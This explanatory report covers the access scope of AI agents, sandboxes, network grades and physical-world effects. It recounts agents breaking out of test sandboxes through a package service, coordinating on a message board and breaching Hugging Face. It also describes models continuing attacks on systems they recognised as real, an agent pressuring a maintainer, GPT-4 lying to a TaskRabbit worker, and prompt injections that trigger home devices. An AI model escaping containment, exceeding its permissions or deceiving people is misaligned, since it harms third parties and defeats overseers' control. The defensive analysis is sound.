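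A browser agent works through web pages. It can open the accounting site and the webmail account where the employee is already logged in, and press any button on either. A computer-use agent with access to the full desktop can also open the spreadsheet program, search the employee's folders for last month's invoice and change the computer's settings. IMDA notes that such an agent can access and do significantly more because it does not rely on specifically defined tools.

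| Scope | What it sees | What it can change | Whose login it uses | What stops it at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in one program | The open document, or everything the program stores | That program's contents | The user's, through the program | The program offers no function for anything outside |
| Agent using an API | The records the service returns | Whatever the API's functions change | A token for the user or for the agent | The service checks the token |
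| Browser agent | Web pages, including those behind a login | Anything the pages' buttons and forms change | The user's open sessions | The browser's rules and each site's own checks |
| Computer-use agent | The screen, and usually files | Anything the programs and settings allow | The user's account, unless the system gives the agent its own | The account's permissions |

Clicking is the most general way for an agent to act, but it is imprecise. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong coordinate or a short delay can cause a misclick. An API call is usually easier to audit, though one call may do more than many clicks. A single click can still be high-risk if it confirms a deletion.

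### The rights of the logged-in person

Operating systems and websites mostly grant permissions by account. If an agent works in an employee's session, an accounting site cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the employee's. The agent can do everything the employee can, including opening any file the account can open and using any site where the employee is logged in.

Google presents this as a protection. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that if employees lack authorisation to access or export certain data, their agents will lack it too. The agent therefore can't exceed the employee's permissions, but this still falls well short of least privilege. Suppose the employee can open 40,000 files on a shared drive but needs only three of them for the invoice. The employer may have accepted such wide access because the employee has no time or reason to look through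 the rest. An agent can search them all quickly, and planted instructions can cause it to do so.

An agent can also use the account in ways the employee wouldn't know how to. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests computer-use agents on long office and professional tasks, and includes an analysis of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 30 of them, the agent read information that applications don't show on screen, such as a browser's internal data. In 12, it reused the credentials of an open session to act outside the visible interface. The agent is therefore limited by the account's technical permissions, which can allow much more than the employee does with a mouse.

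### Copying between applications

A payroll program and an email program may have separate logins and no connection to each other, but an agent that can use both can read a salary in the payroll program and type it into an email.

An agent that can read and write in n applications can move data from any one of them to any other, which gives n(n − 1) possible routes, or 90 for ten applications. Ten agents that each work in one application and share no memory have no such routes. Most of the 90 will be harmless, but a company that reviews its applications one at a time will not have examined any of the routes between them.

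Users often want agents to copy information between applications. In OSWorld 2.0, 64.8% of the tasks need at least two applications or services. For one task, an expense claim, the agent has to combine receipts from an email account, charges from a bank and personal details from an earlier claim.

Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026) describes an October demonstration of Microsoft's Copilot answering an accountant's request. The agent collected tax documents from several folders, renamed them, compressed them into one file, attached it to an email and waited for the user's approval before sending it. This approval is the last check on documents that had been in separate folders, and the user would have to open the compressed file to see whether the agent had included something it shouldn't have.

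### Separation between websites

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing a page from another. For example, a malicious page in one tab can't read the user's bank page in the next. But an agent that reads both pages can copy data from the bank page to the malicious one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They demonstrated a full attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, in which a malicious page got the agent to copy content from another site and give it to the page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, which would still need a successful prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and had stronger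 security, but their agents were less useful.

The attack also requires fairly loose cookie settings and a sensitive site that lets other pages embed it, so it would not work against every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Their main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that in the more permissive browsers the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

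Google limits the sites a Chrome agent can use in each session. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets: sites the agent may only read, and sites on which it may also click and type. A separate component, which never sees untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. If a task involves ten sites and the agent may act on all of them, it can carry data from any site to any of the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 possible routes. If it can read all ten but act on only two, data can flow only into those two, each from nine other sites, which makes 2 × 9 = 18.

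This was the design in December 2025, but Parker writes that the first version tracked only the sites the agent could act on. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the preconditions for an attack in Chrome two months later. In August 2026, Berschadski also wrote that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate set of read-only sites.

Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model generates to known, public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address. It asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read. It is also meant to pause before purchases and messages, but Parker acknowledges that Google is still improving how accurately it recognises these actions.

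### Windows and phones

Microsoft has tried to separate agents from the user's account with the agent workspace, a preview feature in which each agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session (*Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), this distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's, so an investigator can tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

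The workspace is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, it becomes available to everyone who uses the computer. An agent can then request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In builds from December 2025, the user can choose to always allow this access, have the agent ask each time or refuse. Agents can also open any folder that all users of the machine can open and, by default, any application installed for all users. Having a separate account does limit what an agent can reach, but many people keep most of their important files in those six folders.

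Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced a newer system in June 2026, Microsoft Execution Containers, which sets limits for each agent. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* explains that developers declare which files and network resources an agent needs, and the core of the operating system enforces the list while the agent runs. A coding agent could thus be limited to its project folder. The system offers little protection if a developer declares the whole disk.

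The containers became generally available in October 2026. According to Infobae, Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw already support them, while Claude Code and Perplexity plan to. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that tools for companies to manage the containers centrally will follow "soon". Copilot will have separate switches for reading files and for taking actions in Windows, so a user can allow only the first.

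Phones are stricter by default, because Android and iOS normally keep each app's data away from other apps. An agent that can view the screen and tap, for instance through the accessibility services built for disabled users, gets around much of that separation. Chen and colleagues note that phone interfaces put a lot of meaning into small targets and permission prompts, so a misplaced tap could grant access. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions provide narrower access by letting an assistant request only the actions that an app's developer has declared. An agent limited to those actions is closer to one that uses an API than to one that operates the whole phone.

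### What computer-use agents can complete

OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. An automatic check compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for those it does pass. These are the best results for five of the seven models tested:

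| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

The gap between the columns is partly arithmetic, because an agent must pass every checkpoint to fully complete a task. An agent that had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would fully complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of its tasks. On the older version of the test, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 completes 83.5%. Long tasks were much harder. In a breakdown covering four of the models, none fully completed any of the 17 tasks estimated to take more than 163 minutes.

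Low completion rates don't make these agents harmless, since an agent may change many things before it fails. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim, but a submitted claim can still have wrong fields or missing documents. If the agent had been unable to submit the claim, the user could have corrected any errors in the draft.

The researchers also checked some tasks for side effects. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without detecting the secret key in it. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

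Agents bypassed the visible interface in a third of the 216 runs analysed. Opus 4.7 did so in 45 of its 108 runs, mostly by changing the system's environment, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27. This isn't always harmful, and editing a file directly can be quicker than clicking through menus. But a user who supervises the agent by watching the screen will miss some of what it does.

### OS-Harm and OS-Blind

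OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) tests whether computer-use agents take harmful actions, including when a user openly asks for them. An action counts as harmful if it violates typical acceptable-use policies or compromises security, privacy or data integrity. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) adopts this definition for OS-Blind, a successor to OS-Harm.

OS-Blind has 300 tasks that use eight applications, including a browser, an imitation of Gmail and a code editor. The user always asks for something innocent. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the environment, such as a fake login page. Opening the page counts as safe, but entering the user's details does not. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by carrying out the task, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords to someone outside the company.

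| Agent | Harm when the danger is in the environment | Harm from carrying out the task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 directing Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B, an open model | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |

Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the task as harmful if any run caused harm. Sonnet's 73% therefore means it caused harm in between 24% and 73% of individual runs. Every task contains a hazard by design, so these figures don't estimate how often an agent causes harm in ordinary work.

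Across six agents, the rate averaged 3.8 times the rate on OS-Harm. If 3.8 is the ratio of the two averages, the OS-Harm average was at most about 26%, because no rate can exceed 100%. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the innocent instructions in their tasks. When they rewrote the tasks as openly malicious requests, the rates fell substantially. When the models refused, they usually did so in the first few steps, before the danger had appeared.

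The agent that combined GPT-5 and Sonnet did worse than Sonnet alone, and so did one in which Sonnet played both roles. Ding and colleagues argue that dividing a task into pieces hides its purpose from the model that executes them. The combined agents also had up to 25 steps per task, while Sonnet alone had 15, so they had more opportunity to reach the harmful step.

### When the application is an email client or a code editor

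An agent confined to an email client can still have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Many services also send password-reset links by email, so an agent that controls an inbox may be able to take over other accounts. NIST's grid lists "using one application's interface" as an example of constrained write access in a trusted environment, but that category fits an email agent badly.

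An agent confined to a code editor may still have a shell, because editors such as VS Code include a terminal. The OSWorld 2.0 results give some evidence of this, since agents opened VS Code as a general scripting tool in tasks beyond the nine that require it. Removing the terminal helps only partly, because someone may later run the code the agent writes.

The boundary around an application still has some value. An agent with only an email account can't delete files from the user's disk, and an agent in an editor without network access can't send the project to anyone. The boundary is most informative for programs that can't send data, run code or open arbitrary files, and least informative for those that do all three. For an email client or a code editor, the useful limits are inside the application, such as an access token that only lets the agent write drafts, or in the environment it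 runs in, such as a container.

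## Sandboxes and access to the open internet

Developers may call a coding agent "sandboxed" whether or not its container has a network connection. If it has none, the agent can't send the project to anyone, whatever code an attacker gets it to write. Once an administrator connects the container to the internet, the agent can read pages written by strangers and reach other people's computers.

### What a sandbox separates

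A sandbox can limit an agent's access to files, processes, the network and credentials. Claude Code has a sandbox for the shell commands it runs on a user's machine, and Anthropic's documentation describes how the sandbox handles all four.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. It can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them.

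In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system applies the limits on a command to any programs it starts. The sandbox also stops commands from editing Claude Code's settings files, because a command that could change them might give itself more permissions or arrange for code to run outside the sandbox later.

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary modes Claude Code prompts the user before adding a site.

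**Credentials.** The cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's real login for the code-hosting site GitHub outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is sending and where, then attaches the real login. This lets the agent use the login without being able to copy it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network, because a gap in either limit can undo the other. With an open network, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys. Without limits on files, it could change a program that later runs outside the sandbox and regain network access that way.

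### Fewer approval requests

Anthropic added this sandbox in October 2025, partly because Claude Code was asking for approval so often that users might stop reading the requests. Commands inside the sandbox can run without approval, which cut the number of requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The remaining requests are also more likely to matter, since many of them concern something outside the sandbox. But Anthropic doesn't report whether users made fewer mistakes or agents did less damage.

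Letting an agent run commands without approval is only as safe as the sandbox that contains it, and the sandbox may not be running. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also retry it outside, usually after an approval check but in one mode without any. Administrators can turn off both the retries and the unsandboxed runs when a component is missing.

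Claude Code's sandbox, like the Codex sandbox, covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To confine all of these together, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer).

### Grades of network access

| Grade | What it lets in | What it lets out |
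|---|---|---|
| None | Only what people put in the sandbox | Nothing, until someone takes the output elsewhere |
| Approved addresses | Anything on those sites, including strangers' text if they host it | Anything those sites accept, such as uploads |
| Fetch-only | Pages from anywhere on the web, or from a stored copy of it | The addresses the agent requests, which can themselves carry data |
| Open | Anything | Anything the agent's programs can send, including attacks |

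An open internet connection adds risk because hostile text can reach the agent and take control of it, and the agent can then affect outside systems.

The middle two grades have no fixed order. A fetch-only agent may open a hostile page anywhere on the web, but it can't upload a file. An agent limited to one code-hosting site can reach far less of the web but may be able to publish there. A company worried mainly about instructions planted in web pages might choose a short list of trusted sites, while one worried about changes to outside systems might choose fetch-only access.

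A list of approved addresses restricts an agent much less if even one entry is broad. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, lists three network settings for Claude Code's cloud environment: disabled, limited and full. The default is limited, but its approved list includes GitHub, where anyone can publish. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leave. The proxy on a user's machine also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program may be able to reach sites not on the list.

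OpenAI used similar grades of access in the environment where it trains and tests models. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, some agents had no internet access, some could install software packages from an internal service, and others could view web content through a controlled cache. In May 2026, agents that were online through the cache found six access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site. That counts as a write, even though the cache sounds like fetch-only access.

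### Three tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted on real systems. In all three cases, the testers had left out some of the safeguards normally used on released models, to measure the most the models could do.

| Tester | Network access intended | Network access the agents had | Did agents break through a barrier to get online? |
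|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, apart from the internal package service | Open internet, through that service | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | Open internet | No |
| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | No |

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. The package service undermined both limits because every agent could send it requests and it had its own internet connection for downloading packages. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had no permission to use the internet, but a chain of permitted interactions connected them to it. On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service and got online.

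Stronger isolation around each agent would not have been enough. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When one of them then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got past those controls through the package service.

The agents could also leave messages for one another in the service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

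The number of agents matters even before they communicate. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the agents share a message board, one agent's success can be enough for all of them. The 1 in 10,000 figure is hypothetical, but METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

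At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account on another service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

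METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scoring software didn't contain, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

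OpenAI had evidence by late May that agents were getting past the sandbox boundary, when an internal team noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and later rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

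METR investigated independently, but it covered mainly 7 to 13 July, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Those claims include OpenAI's judgement, made in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, questioning why sandboxed agents had access to such a service at all. OpenAI said they had access because some tasks needed software packages. It has since removed the service from the research environment, where it also initially blocked all outgoing connections. OpenAI is now building controls meant to stop a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet.

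### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

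| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, then further systems at a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
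| Internal research model (one run) | One company's online application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false description of the sandbox misled the models as well as the testers. Anthropic thinks telling Claude it had internet access might have changed its behaviour. Accurate information probably would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which kept going in all four runs after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

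Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate could be misleading for an agent that is stuck. In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its intended target, much as OpenAI's agents did when their tasks were impossible.

The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that Anthropic paused training and strengthened its security procedures.

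### AISI's tests with the internet on

AISI's sandbox was meant only to protect the institute's other systems, and it did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* likewise reports that no agent broke out. AISI had deliberately left the internet open.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

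In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

These tasks were also hard, and errors in some of the instructions made the tasks appear impossible without going out of scope. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet against real targets.

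AISI had given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Downloading requires much less access than this, since an open connection also lets an agent create accounts and contact people. OpenAI met the same need with a package service, which gave agents narrower access. That failed too, but only after agents had found previously unknown flaws, whereas AISI's agents could use the connection they already had.

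AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, along with finer network controls. Its staff will also have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default for these tests.

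### What carries over to ordinary use

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report is a third, but all three concern agents that had been told to break into something. Safeguards were also missing. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but it would still be a mistake to apply the rates from these tests to an office assistant.

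The mistakes in configuration are easier to imagine happening elsewhere. A developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox on a machine that lacks a required component may have no sandbox, and an ordinary company can misunderstand a supplier as Anthropic did. An agent can use a connection that its owner believes is closed even when it isn't attacking anything.

### Testing the boundary

Until someone tests a sandbox, the label describes only what its builders intended. The simplest test is to try, from inside the sandbox, to open a web page that should be blocked and a file that should be hidden. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. But it must run the same way the agent's commands do. Anthropic advises users in its documentation to have Claude run the test commands, because commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

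A tester also has to check what each service available to the agent can reach. An agent inside OpenAI's sandbox could have been unable to open a web page directly but still able to reach the internet through the package service.

Passing a test does not prove that a sandbox is secure either. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents combined several unknown flaws to get past it. A test shows only that a tester with a certain level of skill found no way through on a certain day. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its boundaries continuously. For an access class that depends on a sandbox, a useful record would include the routes tested, the tester's skill, and what has changed since.

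## How digital agents cause physical effects

An agent that can only send messages over a network can still cause physical events, because machines and people act on the messages they receive. Similarly, an agent that files IT tickets can get a server restarted even if it has no permissions on that server. However, classification schemes tend to treat physical action separately. NIST's taxonomy lists robotic arms as a type of tool, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give physical environments the highest ratings in their efficacy matrix.

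| Route | Steps | Usual checks | Where a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The agent sends a command, and a robot or instrument carries it out | Approval of commands, speed and force limits | Before the command, or at the off switch |
| Connected devices | The agent sends a request to an online service, which operates a lock, heater or valve | Login, confirmation prompts, limits built into the device | At the prompt, or at the device |
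| Services | The agent submits an order or design, and a company makes, tests or delivers something | Payment, checks on the order and the customer | Before production, dispatch or delivery |
| People | The agent makes a request, and someone carries it out | The person's own judgement, a platform's rules | The person can refuse |

### Direct control of robots

A language model can control a robot by writing a program for it, or by choosing each movement based on camera images and other sensor data.

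*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 programming test in which eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned them to a team with Claude and a team without. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. These results come from two small teams on a single day, and Anthropic suspects the difference would have been smaller for people less used to working with AI.

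During the experiment, the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot carried out the command, and the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anything. The people on the team made the arithmetic mistake, but an agent could make the same one, and bystanders would have the same few seconds to react.

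*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into a robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball, because its program moved the robot behind the ball but didn't control the ball well enough when knocking it back.

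Choosing each movement is harder in real time. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra directed a simulated robot's gripper and succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%). But the simulator paused while the model worked out each command, whereas real objects can keep moving. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports only one full success in 33 trials of Astra on real robots across 12 tasks. The researchers kept these trials from around a safety stop and never completed the official test. The tasks and robots also differed from those in the simulation, so the two success rates don't measure how much harder the real world is.

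Connecting an agent to hardware may soon take less work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a proposal previewed in August 2026 that would give agents a common way to find and operate programmable devices. If manufacturers adopt it, connecting to a robot could become routine, whereas in the 2025 experiment the team without Claude had still not connected to one by lunchtime.

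### Connected devices

Many locks, heaters and lights take commands from an online service, so an assistant with access to that service can operate them without any information about the hardware.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested whether outsiders could misuse the access that Google's Gemini assistants have. Working only on their own accounts, they planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as one about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the planted text. In some demonstrations, this led the assistant to switch on a boiler or open a window, though the user had asked for neither and the attacker had no access to the home's devices.

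The experiment covered 14 attack scenarios, many of them purely digital. Nassi and colleagues judged 73% of the threats they analysed to be high to critical risks, using a scale adapted from a car-industry standard. On this scale, the safety impact is moderate for turning on a boiler, severe for opening a window (because a burglar could get in), and critical for hijacking a moving car. The 73% figure reflects their judgment of possible attacks, not how often such attacks happen or succeed.

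Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Before the study came out, Google added more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions and improved its detection of planted instructions. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. A confirmation prompt helps most if it names the device and the action, because a user who asked about a meeting has reason to distrust a request to open a window.

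Industrial controllers, which run equipment such as pumps and valves, can also take commands over a network. The Gemini experiment doesn't show how easily an agent could misuse them. Plants often keep controllers on separate networks and have independent safety systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. If staff connect an agent to a controller, the separate network no longer protects it from that agent, so the plant relies more on its safety system.

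### Services that make and test things

An agent without its own equipment can still run experiments by submitting them online to a company that performs them for customers. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called Coscientist, which used GPT-4 with four commands: search the web, search documentation, run Python code and run an experiment.

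Coscientist planned two chemical reactions and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses liquids. The program first used a wrong command for the heating module, and Coscientist corrected it after checking the documentation. Both reactions produced the intended substance. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Coscientist also wrote code for an analysis at a commercial cloud laboratory, which customers operate through software. The code ran successfully, but the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. Successful code execution therefore doesn't guarantee that the physical step went well.

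*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes another early system, ChemCrow, which used IBM's remotely operated equipment to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts.

More recently, Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a protein outside living cells. Each round of the experiment had five steps:

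1. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells.
2. A program rejected designs that broke its rules, for example on ingredients, volumes or layout.
3. Other software converted the accepted designs into instructions for the machines, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. The machines mixed the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours and measured the protein.
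5. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

Staff prepared and loaded the ingredients, which gave them a chance to stop a run, but they didn't have to approve each recipe. In two of the six rounds, the researchers chose at random from the designs that passed the program's checks.

After six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698. GPT-5 accounts for only part of the reduction, because staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the reactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to improve procedures and handle ingredients.

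Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of 480 plates. (The 480 is the sum of their round-by-round counts, but elsewhere they report more than 580.) In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the mixtures exceeded the permitted total. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. The checks missed both flaws, and staff discovered them only after the machines had used the materials. The researchers then added a rule to prevent the volume error.

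These checks mainly tested whether the laboratory could carry out a design. A laboratory that accepts orders from strangers also needs to decide whether to fill each order, for example by checking whether the product could be dangerous.

### People hired or asked to act

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied to the worker. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had told GPT-4 to hire someone to create an account on a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reports that the evaluators supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance, and that a researcher carried out GPT-4's clicks and typing because it had no browser.

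GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who created the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help.

After solving one puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The evaluators had given it a false human identity, but nobody had written this lie for it. The worker solved the next puzzle too, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

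The GPT-4 test shows how a worker's judgement can fail as a check. The worker noticed something odd and asked about it, then accepted a false answer. The same kind of check worked in AISI's tests, where a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. The GPT-4 test doesn't show that the model could have hired someone without help, and the job itself took place on a screen.

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents find and pay people through MCP to do physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* gives examples such as collecting a parcel, or holding up a sign in public for $100. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the site initially claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for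 any task*.

Neither number measures how much work agents have commissioned. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that some jobs attracted several applicants but remained unfinished, and that people often still seemed to be setting up the tasks. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) described the site's success as symbolic for now.

A worker can refuse an errand that looks harmful, but may not know the errand's purpose. One person could photograph a building's entrance while another collects a parcel and a third delivers it, each seeing only an ordinary job. Ding and colleagues suggested that splitting up a task also hides its purpose from AI models.

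### Speed, copying, cost and repair

Physical processes can take a long time no matter which model directs them. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that simulates greenhouse experiments, is based on trials that occupy a greenhouse compartment for half a year. Once a trial has started, the grower can only continue the crop or destroy it.

| | Digital action | Physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often under a second | From seconds for a robot's movement to half a year for a crop |
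| Copying | One program can run on thousands of machines | Usually needs another robot, plate or worker |
| Cost per attempt | Mostly computing | Also materials, wear or wages |
| Repair | Often quick if a backup exists | Someone may have to fix or replace an object |

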